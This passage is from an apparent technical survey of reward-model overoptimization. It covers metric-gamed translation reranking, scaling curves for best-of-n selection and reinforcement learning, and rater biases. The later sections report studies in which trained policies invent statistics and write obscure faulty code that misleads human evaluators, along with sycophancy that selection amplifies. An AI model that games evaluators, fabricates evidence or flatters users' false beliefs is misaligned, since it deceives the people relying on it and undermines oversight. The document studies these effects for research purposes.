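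### Reranking in machine translation

The best evidence on this comes from machine translation, where researchers have for years selected translations by automatic metrics and then paid professionals to judge the results. A metric such as COMET or MetricX is a model trained to predict human quality ratings, so it functions as a reward model. Some metrics compare a translation with a human reference translation. Others, called quality-estimation metrics, compare it only with the source text, and picking the candidate they score highest is ordinary best-of-n. A related method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, uses a reference-based metric without a human reference. It scores each candidate against the other candidates and picks the one with the best average score.

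In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each text and selected among them with many metrics. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word and involves no selection. For six language pairs, professional raters marked errors in the translations of 400 passages per pair, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). The automatic scores below are averages over 14 language pairs, and the human scores are for Chinese to English.

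| Evaluated by | Greedy | Selected with MetricX | Selected with MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| XCOMET-XXL (higher is better) | 82.3 | 85.5 | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL (higher is better) | 76.8 | 79.0 | 78.3 |
| chrF, letter overlap with a reference (higher is better) | 57.2 | 50.3 | 49.3 |
| Human raters, news (lower is better) | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
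| Human raters, user reviews (lower is better) | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human raters, manuals (lower is better) | 1.70 | 2.60 | 2.98 |

Selecting translations with MetricX cut the MetricX error score by more than half, and scores on the other trained metrics also improved. Human raters, however, found the selected Chinese–English translations significantly worse than the greedy ones. Results for English to German were mixed. MetricX selections had more errors than greedy decoding in news (3.47 against 1.95) but slightly fewer in speech transcripts (3.37 against 3.59). Across all six language pairs, selecting with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. Earlier studies had found that people preferred metric-selected translations. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from better fluency, and that modern language models are already fluent. Each translation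 had only one rater, but the same person rated all the versions of a passage, so a harsh rater would not favour either method.

In one example, the source text reports a seller saying that an item hasn't shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. Selecting by MetricX score produced a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. It scored better than the greedy version, but a human rater marked the change as a severe accuracy error. Selecting by XCOMET-XXL score produced the same translation, so checking MetricX against XCOMET-XXL would not have exposed the mistake. CometKiwi23-XXL, however, scored the translation well below the greedy version.

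Combining metrics that make different mistakes should therefore help. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric in a group and chose the candidate with the best average rank. Human raters judged these translations significantly better than greedy ones, and one combination had the best human scores in five of the six language pairs.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, found the same bias with a different translation model and 20 candidates per text. For English to Chinese, selecting with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38, while the score from BLEURT, another trained metric, fell from 72.89 to 72.55. Selecting with BLEURT raised the BLEURT score and lowered the COMET score. In an existing conversion table, a COMET gain that large corresponds to people preferring the new system more than 90 percent of the time, but the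 table covers systems whose outputs were not selected with COMET. Selecting with a language-model judge had a similar effect. When Prometheus 2 chose the Chinese–English translations, its own average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06 and the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

A metric related to the one used for selection may grade the selected outputs no better. In the 2024 competition at WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, a system that selected with COMET came first in every language pair by automatic metrics, but not by human judgment. Pombal and colleagues measured how well several metrics reproduced the human comparisons between this system and its strongest rivals. COMET's agreement with the human comparisons was 0.68, where 1 is perfect, while XCOMET and MetricX had about 0.65. They then trained a model to predict a translation's COMET score from other metrics,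 using translations that COMET had not selected, and replaced the inflated scores with its predictions, which raised agreement only to 0.685.

In August 2025, the organisers of that year's competition warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that their automatic ranking might favour systems that rerank their outputs. They averaged five metrics, including two language-model judges, to dilute the bias of each. However, they noted that trained metrics tend to agree with one another and that some entrants had used the judging method as a reward.

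Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) published the human results in November, in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Automatic metrics had ranked the system Shy-hunyuan-MT first in every language pair but one. Human raters placed it between 8th and 12th for English to Japanese, where it scored 79.9 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.8. For English to Egyptian Arabic, it scored 3.2, while GPT-4.1, which was well behind it in the automatic ranking, scored 77.0. Systems in that language pair often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, a mistake that quality-estimation metrics would probably miss.

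Shy-hunyuan-MT still shared first place for English to Korean and English to Italian, and it was the best of the smaller, open systems in ten language pairs. Its developers had trained it with reinforcement learning on a metric closely related to one of the five, and on the same judging method with a different language model. Kocmi and colleagues give this as a possible reason for the gap. The system was trained against a metric rather than using best-of-n, but they found similar drops for other systems, some of which used metrics for reranking.

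The organisers also used the automatic ranking to choose which systems people would evaluate. They took the eight best smaller systems and then the best of the rest, up to about 18 per language pair. Because of this range restriction, any correlation between automatic and human scores among those 18 probably understates how well the metrics separate good systems from bad ones over the full range. Selecting this way also gave systems tuned to the metrics a better chance of reaching the human evaluation.

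In 2026, some entrants moved from scoring candidates separately to comparing them. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a round-robin vote in which a language model compares candidates, and reports a much higher correlation with human judgments than standard metric-based selection. The improvement in the chosen translations also depends on how much the candidates differ. WMT (2026) kept human evaluation for that year's competition.

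## Human ratings as selection by the score gets stronger

In the joint normal model, the average quality of the selected outputs rises steadily with their score, so stronger selection has diminishing returns but never makes the outputs worse. To test whether real outputs behave this way, researchers select with one reward model at several strengths and collect new reference ratings at each. People gave the ratings in the earliest experiments. Many later experiments used a second reward model instead, which made it practical to test much stronger selection but did not show whether people would agree with that model's ratings.

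### Summaries trained with weaker and stronger penalties

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarization policies against the same 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, using a different KL penalty weight for each. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. The reward model's scores also predict how often people should prefer each policy's summaries, so the researchers could compare predicted and actual preference rates at each penalty weight.

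Labellers judged that light training improved the summaries. With more training, their preference for the summaries was lower than the reward model predicted, and then it declined. By the end of the series, at a KL divergence of about 250 nats, the predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices. The two policies behind the study's main results were trained against later reward models and stopped at 18 and 14 nats. After an adjustment for length, labellers preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65 percent of the time.

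Agreement on individual pairs fell as well. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries from a single policy and checked how often a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with a labeller:

| Policy that wrote both summaries | Reward model and labeller | Two labellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, before reinforcement learning | 70.8% (±1.8) | 68.6% (±1.7) |
| 6.7 billion parameters, before reinforcement learning | 69.7% (±1.1) | 70.8% (±2.6) |
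| 6.7 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning | 62.3% (±2.1) | 60.4% (±5.9) |

The reward model's agreement with labellers was seven or eight percentage points lower on the trained policy's outputs, but labellers also agreed with each other less often, so the pairs had probably become harder to judge. Labellers still preferred this policy's summaries to the human-written ones, so the lower agreement does not mean that training had failed. ROUGE, an older measure that counts word overlap with a reference summary, did worse than the reward model. Its agreement with labellers fell from about 57 percent to 50 percent, which is no better than chance.

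Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n with n up to 2,048, selecting by ROUGE or by one of three reward models. Labellers' preference for the ROUGE selections peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than that for the reward models' selections. At the same average reward-model score, labellers judged summaries from best-of-n and from reinforcement learning about equally good, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy further in KL divergence.

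### How far best-of-n moves the outputs

The formula quoted earlier for the KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on n, provided there are no ties. To derive it, we rank every response the policy might write by its proxy score. A response's position, u, is the share of responses that score lower. For a random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For best-of-n to return a response at position u, one of the n samples must be that response and the other n − 1 must score lower. Best-of-n is therefore n × u^(n−1) times as likely to return it as the original policy is to write it.

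The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio among the winners:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × average of log u

Among the winners, log u averages −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence does not depend on the quality of the score. It grows slowly with n, from 0.19 nats for n = 2 to 3.2 for n = 64 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

### Best-of-64 answers from WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to answer questions by searching the web and quoting what they found. They first trained the models on human demonstrations. They then trained reward models on about 16,000 human comparisons, and used the reward models for both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning.

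People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary answers 68 percent of the time, and preferred answers from the policy trained with reinforcement learning to the ordinary ones 58 percent of the time. Combining the two methods added little to best-of-64 alone. Reinforcement learning moved the policy by about 12 nats, nearly four times as far as best-of-64, for a smaller gain. One possible reason, according to Nakano and colleagues, is that the reward model may have been less reliable on outputs from reinforcement learning, because it was trained mostly on outputs from the demonstration-trained policies and from best-of-n. Best-of-64 also had 64 chances to find useful web pages.

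Human comparisons at every n would have cost too much, so Nakano and colleagues trained a second, "validation" reward model on separate comparisons and used it to score the selected outputs. Its scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. They expected it to overestimate quality at larger n, where the selected outputs would start to be ones that both reward models overrate. They also found that its scores predicted human preferences less well for policies trained with reinforcement learning.

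Their method for estimating the average result at each n is useful wherever someone already has a pool of rated responses. Draw N responses once and sort them from lowest to highest proxy score. The response in position i wins a random subset of size n with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is because the other n − 1 members of the subset must come from the i − 1 responses below it. Weighting the reference ratings by these probabilities gives the expected rating for every n up to N, with no new samples.

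For the four invented answers about the blue sky, the results are:

| n | Average proxy score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Weak selection helps by removing the off-topic and over-technical answers. Stronger selection returns the confident answer with the error more often, so the rating falls while the proxy score keeps rising. This is overoptimization on a single prompt. A developer would average such curves over many prompts. Anyone who measured only n = 1 and n = 4 would see a small improvement and miss that the rating was higher at n = 2.

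### Predicted and measured preference at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the preferences predicted by a reward model with those measured in people. The researchers saved copies of a 52-billion-parameter policy at several points in training. Crowdworkers chatted with two copies at a time and chose the better response at each turn. The researchers used these choices to calculate Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players. A one-point lead in reward-model score should correspond to about 174 Elo points, so the two measures can be compared on the same scale.

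The crowdworkers' ratings rose substantially during training but did not match the reward model's predictions. The researchers attribute a significant part of the mismatch to distributional shift, a change in the kind of data between training and use. On ordinary held-out data, a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons had been very well calibrated.

The final reward model's accuracy also varied with the source of the pairs. It was 74 percent on pairs mostly from the original policy, 70 percent on pairs from best-of-n (usually with n = 16), and 67 percent on pairs from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Unfamiliar text can't fully explain the drop, because this reward model had trained on data from all three sources. Another reason is that good responses are harder to tell apart.

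A separate experiment used a second reward model in place of human raters. The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against one of the two. Both reward models gave similar scores early in policy training. Later, the one used to train the policies gave higher scores than the other, and this gap appeared sooner with small reward models than with large ones. The researchers call the test inconclusive because both reward models could make the same mistakes.

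Overoptimization was also visible in the policies' responses. Some early policies answered every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated response, such as advising users to seek professional help at any sign of displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were at the upper extreme of the reward model's training data, while their helpfulness scores could still improve.

Anthropic addressed this by collecting comparisons of the trained policies' outputs, retraining the reward model and repeating the process. To test the approach, the researchers trained two policies with identical settings except for the reward model's data. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the original policy's outputs, and the other learned from the same number drawn equally from the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture, so labels on selected outputs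 helped more than the same number of additional labels on ordinary ones.

### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues traced a more precise curve by using the gold reward model described earlier for every reference rating. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. In the main experiments, they used these smaller models either to select responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy or to train that policy. They set the original policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one.

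With both methods, the gold score first rose and later fell as optimisation against the smaller model continued. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

A larger α means faster improvement, and a larger β means the improvement fades sooner. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails at the very start of training.

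Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the results they used to choose it.

A calculation with invented values, α = 0.8 and β = 0.16, shows what such a curve means in practice:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
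|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.93 |

The score peaks near n = 1,400, but 16 candidates already give 79 percent of the possible gain. Increasing n from 1,000 to 60,000 lowers the score by only 7 percent, because each tenfold increase in n adds just 2.3 nats of KL divergence. With these values, using too many candidates wastes a lot of computation but does little harm. In reinforcement learning, the growth of KL divergence does not slow in this way. Without a penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

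Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimisation. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every reward-model size, while β shrank smoothly as size increased. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger, 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier.

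Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead of against KL divergence. This fits Stiennon and colleagues' finding that human labellers judged summaries from the two methods to be about equally good at the same average score. The resemblance was not exact in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy score for the same early gains in gold score but eventually reached a higher peak.

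Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh labels. If a developer divides d into k equal steps and retrains at each one, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score rises by βd log k. They did not test this, but Anthropic's crowdworker comparison also suggests that retraining helps.

The decline in the gold score does not fit the joint normal model, so the errors among the highest-scoring outputs must differ from what that model assumes. Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall with human ratings, so the general shape is not just a product of using a gold model. Human ratings could still peak at a different point.

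### Noisy labels and groups of reward models

The gold model in that experiment labelled pairs without error, unlike human labellers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the design with open models and reversed 25 percent of the labels in some runs. Its gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, so the reference ratings again came from a model rather than from people. The smaller reward models reached 60 to 75 percent accuracy on validation pairs, and n went up to 12,500.

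A single reward model again led to overoptimization. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, with different random starting weights and data order, and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With a 44-million-parameter reward model and best-of-n, combining scores raised the final gold score by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. The average still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken model can raise the average. The lowest score and the disagreement penalty showed no overoptimization.

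In reinforcement learning, using the lowest of the five reward models' scores or penalizing disagreement among them reduced overoptimization. Coste and colleagues eliminated the rest by adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, they needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. All five models learned from the same labels, so combining them can reveal errors that differ between training runs, but not a preference or mistake that all five learned from the labels.

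### Forecasting the gain before selecting

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) gives a way to estimate how much a proxy will help without first generating thousands of responses. The method uses a few hundred responses that already have proxy scores and at least two human ratings each.

They model weak selection as a change in weights. Each response gets a weight proportional to e^(t × score). At t = 0 all weights are equal, and increasing t gradually moves weight towards high scores. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce exactly this distribution if it optimised perfectly. For each t, one can calculate the weighted average of the human ratings and the KL divergence from equal weights. The forecast is

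gain ≈ A√d + Bd

where d is now the KL divergence itself, not its square root as in Gao and colleagues' formulas. With that change of notation, their best-of-n formula has the same form. But they fitted their coefficients to results from strong selection, whereas Choi and colleagues calculate A and B beforehand from how scores and ratings relate near the starting point.

A measures alignment between the proxy and the human ratings:

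A = √2 × correlation × standard deviation of the ratings

B measures curvature, which is whether the benefit speeds up or slows down as selection strengthens. If z is the score in standard deviations from its average and q is the rating minus its average, then

B = average(q × z²) − (2/3) × average(q × z) × average(z³)

The first term compares responses with extreme scores to those in the middle. The second corrects for skewed scores, because a long tail of high scores changes how much reweighting a given KL divergence allows. This correction is zero if the scores are symmetric.

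Two proxies with the same correlation can have different values of B. Suppose two reward models score the same responses, and each sorts them into three equal groups with low, middle and high scores. The scores are evenly spaced. The average human ratings are:

| Score group | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Middle | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| High | 5.0 | 4.5 |

In both columns, the high group is rated two points higher than the low group. With evenly spaced scores and equal groups, the middle group doesn't affect the correlation, so both reward models have the same correlation and the same A, 1.15. But B is 0 for reward model 1 and −0.5 for reward model 2, whose highest-scoring responses are rated lower than its middle ones. At d = 0.10, selection is weak, so the forecast gains are close, at 0.37 and 0.32 points. Keeping only the high group would gain one point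 with reward model 1 and half a point with reward model 2.

Choi and colleagues tested the forecasts on existing human ratings of news summaries (SummEval), translations (WMT) and short stories (OpenMEVA). They estimated A and B from 30 percent of the responses, predicted the gain on the other 70 percent, and repeated this with 50 random splits. In three of the four main tests, the "proxy" was one human rater and the reference was the average of the others. In the fourth, GPT-4o supplied the proxy score. These are the results at d = 0.10, each in the units of its own ratings:

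| Responses and proxy | Average actual gain | Error of A√d + Bd | Error of A√d alone | Error using rater reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, human rater | 0.2147 | 0.0174 | 0.0310 | 0.0880 |
| Translations, human rater | 0.8524 | 0.0846 | 0.1298 | 0.6230 |
| Stories, human rater | 0.3327 | 0.0148 | 0.0162 | 0.0207 |
| News summaries, GPT-4o | 0.0680 | 0.0118 | 0.0165 | 0.1508 |

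A forecast of no gain would have an error equal to the average actual gain, so the full formula did much better in every test. Adding B reduced the error by 9 to 44 percent. The baseline in the last column uses only the spread of the ratings and scores, not the relationship between them. For GPT-4o, the baseline's error was more than twice that of forecasting no gain. Human ratings can be consistent without a proxy agreeing with them. More flexible statistical methods did about as well as the formula when they used the same information.

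B is also hard to estimate. Its confidence interval included zero in 25 to 53 percent of the splits. When the researchers gave 1 percent of the OpenMEVA responses extremely high proxy scores, the new estimates of B were almost unrelated to the original ones. The researchers recommend reporting the forecast with and without B in such cases.

Choi and colleagues tested the forecast mostly under very weak selection, up to a KL divergence of d = 0.10, whereas best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.19. For normally distributed scores, d = 0.10 raises the average score by 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for best-of-2. Only four of the 2,101 best-of-n results they examined fell within that range, all with n = 2 and a proxy that gave most responses the same top score. A negative B indicates that gains are slowing, but not where they will peak or whether they will turn into losses.

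The main tests also reweighted all responses together, so part of the gain could come from differences between prompts, which best-of-n cannot use. The estimation and test responses could share prompts and source models, which probably made forecasting easier than it would be on new prompts.

In one experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on 968 preference pairs labelled by one reward model and used another reward model, never involved in training, as the reference. People rated none of the outputs. The researchers took 32 existing responses to each of 200 prompts and reweighted them according to how much more likely the trained policy was to write them, rather than generating new responses.

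At an average KL divergence of 0.04, the gain was 0.021 points, about half of the 0.042 that ideal reweighting by the proxy score would have achieved. The forecast averaged about 0.038, closer to the ideal figure than to the actual gain. Its average error was 0.017, only slightly better than the 0.021 error from forecasting no gain. A forecast based on accurate coefficients can therefore still overstate the benefit if training changes the policy in ways that do not raise the score efficiently.

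### Other tests from 2026

Some recent best-of-n tests compare the selected outputs with something other than human ratings. *C2* (2026) reports results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with known answers. An 8-billion-parameter policy wrote the candidates, and two reward models that reason before scoring chose among them. From n = 4 to n = 16, the share of correct answers rose from 41.4 to 44.4 percent with one reward model and from 43.9 to 47.5 percent with the other. These gains are only six and seven questions, so they are weak evidence of improvement. The test also covers only the early part of the range in which Gao and colleagues found a rise and fall.

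*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes a best-of-8 test on 1,000 prompts in which two other reward models graded the selected responses. Such a test can compare ways of training a reward model, but it cannot show the n at which the gains stop because it uses only one value of n.

The 2025 WMT translation competition collected new human ratings, but it compared finished systems from different developers, so its results cannot show how much optimisation it takes for scores and human judgments to diverge.

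## Rater mistakes that selection favours

In the experiments above, falling human ratings showed that selection had gone too far. Ratings do not fall in this way if raters make the same mistake as the reward model. Labellers' independent errors partly average out over many labels, but a mistake that most raters share does not. A reward model that learns the shared mistake agrees better with held-out labels from similar raters. Selection then favours responses that trigger the mistake, and the raters approve of them.

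### How approval can rise while correctness falls

Suppose a policy answers factual questions. Half its answers are correct, 40 percent are plainly wrong, and 10 percent are wrong but backed by invented statistics. Hurried raters accept 70 percent of the correct answers, 20 percent of the plainly wrong ones and 80 percent of those with invented statistics. In side-by-side comparisons, they choose either of the other kinds over a plainly wrong answer 90 percent of the time, and they choose an answer with invented statistics over a correct one 60 percent of the time.

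Reward model 1 gives all correct answers one score and all wrong answers a lower one. Reward model 2 has learned the raters' habit and puts invented statistics first, correct answers second and plainly wrong answers last. Among random pairs with two different kinds of answer, 69 percent match a correct answer with a plainly wrong one, 17 percent match a correct answer with invented statistics, and 14 percent match the two wrong kinds. If ties count as half right, the accuracies against the raters' choices are

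reward model 1: 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.4 + 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.76

reward model 2: 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.6 + 0.14 × 0.9 = 0.85

Best-of-n then gives these results:

| n | Model 1: correct | Model 1: accepted by raters | Model 2: correct | Model 2: accepted by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51% | 50% | 51% |
| 2 | 75% | 61% | 65% | 64% |
| 4 | 94% | 68% | 63% | 72% |
| 16 | 100% | 70% | 19% | 78% |

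A developer who chose by accuracy would take reward model 2, and new human ratings would seem to confirm the choice at every n above 1. Hiring more raters would not help, because if the labels were majority votes from a large group, reward model 2 would be 100 percent accurate and reward model 1 would still be 76 percent accurate. Testing on verified answers would reveal the problem, because reward model 2 ranks the correct answer above the wrong one in only 80 percent of the pairs that contain one of each.

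### Confident style and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They told language models to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or gave no instruction about style. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers annotated a subset themselves as an estimate of the true error rate. Leaving out refusals, the shares of responses marked as containing a factual error were:

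| Requested style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. Their ordering of the styles was the reverse of the researchers', and two differences don't easily explain this: the researchers knew the hypothesis, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. Ratings of assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality at 0.68, so a reward model trained on such ratings could easily learn to favour a confident tone.

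### Evaluators after training on human feedback

Hosking and colleagues used instructions to vary the style. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training would lead a model to give misleading answers without being instructed to. In a reading task, a policy chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

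For the reading task, the researchers trained policies against either a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes or one based on human judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward correlated more strongly with the students' judgments (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49), so it was the better reward by the usual standard of agreement with people.

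Correctness barely changed in training, but the evaluators' judgments did:

| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong judgments | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

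The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the policy was trained. On programs, the student evaluators spent slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In one reading example, the trained policy invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained policy's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. One such program passed 26.8 percent of the full test set, while the untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent but failed the first test a student tried.

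In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the reading results. They inspected the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of examples lacked the information needed to answer, so the policy could not learn to be right. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could only judge whether an argument sounded good. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer policy model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the proxy score increased. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they tested only this setting.

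In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers argue that cutting long inputs is common in practice, and that withholding the passage simulates raters who have no time to read it. Their experiment is therefore a fair test of what happens when the reward cannot track correctness, but a poor guide to how often ordinary training has this effect. The objection applies less to the programming results, although Chandna and colleagues found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions were also cut off, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

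### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favour sycophantic responses, which agree with whoever wrote the prompt. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. A simple regression on these features predicted the human choices with 71.3 percent accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer the more truthful response.

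Sharma and colleagues then selected responses with the reward model used to train Claude 2. Stronger selection increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. Best-of-n selection produced more truthful answers when the reward model scored each answer after a dialogue in which the user asked for the truth, so the model could evidently identify more truthful answers than the ones it normally scored highest.

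*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent analysis, finds a weaker pattern in the human data. It separates cases where agreement is appropriate, such as when a user makes a valid factual claim, from cases that call for correction. A language-model grader rated how strongly each response agreed with the user. The gap below is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

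| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore reasonable. But the largest gap in the table comes from Chatbot Arena users judging responses to invalid moral claims, where agreement is a mistake. Raters in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, slightly preferred pushback on such claims. The datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their raters, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference.

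Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when selection enlarges such a bias. From the n × u^(n−1) weighting derived earlier, where u is a response's position in the score ranking, it follows that best-of-n changes the share of responses with some trait, such as endorsing a user's false belief, by

n × covariance(trait, u^(n−1))

where the trait is 1 if present and 0 if not. Agreement becomes more common if it is over-represented among the top scores. If the policy almost never endorses the false belief, there is little for selection to amplify.

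A reward model that fits raters' choices perfectly can score corrections higher on average than responses that agree with the user, even when raters prefer the agreeing response in most pairs. Suppose raters compare an agreeing response with ten corrections. They prefer it to each of nine corrections 60 percent of the time, but to the tenth, an excellent one, only 1 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry score gap is 0.41 in favour of agreement for each of the nine and 4.60 against it for the tenth. The average gap is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, which favours corrections.

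Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. As n increased, best-of-n selection endorsed the user's error more often on those prompts and less often on the others. An average over all prompts could hide both trends.

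Replacing human raters with a judge model does not necessarily remove these mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with a judge whose instructions emphasised values like empathy and social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than with instructions that suppressed those values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had picked these values because they seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it.

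### Length and formatting

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a preference for length is only partly a mistake. Frick and colleagues' Chatbot Arena votes skew towards longer answers, as do the human labels in PRISM, another preference dataset. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that choosing the longer response matches 57.7 percent of the PRISM labels. It also cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length.

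A very small share of mistaken labels can teach a reward model to prefer certain formatting. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment that added two kinds of false labels to about 71,600 ordinary pairs. In 0.7 percent of training pairs, the label favoured a bold version of an otherwise identical response, and in 1.4 percent it favoured a version formatted as a list. A standard reward model trained on this data preferred bold text 89.0 percent of the time and lists 92.5 percent of the time. These false labels would hardly affect accuracy on an ordinary validation set. Filtering the data reduced the preference but substantially lowered the RewardBench score.

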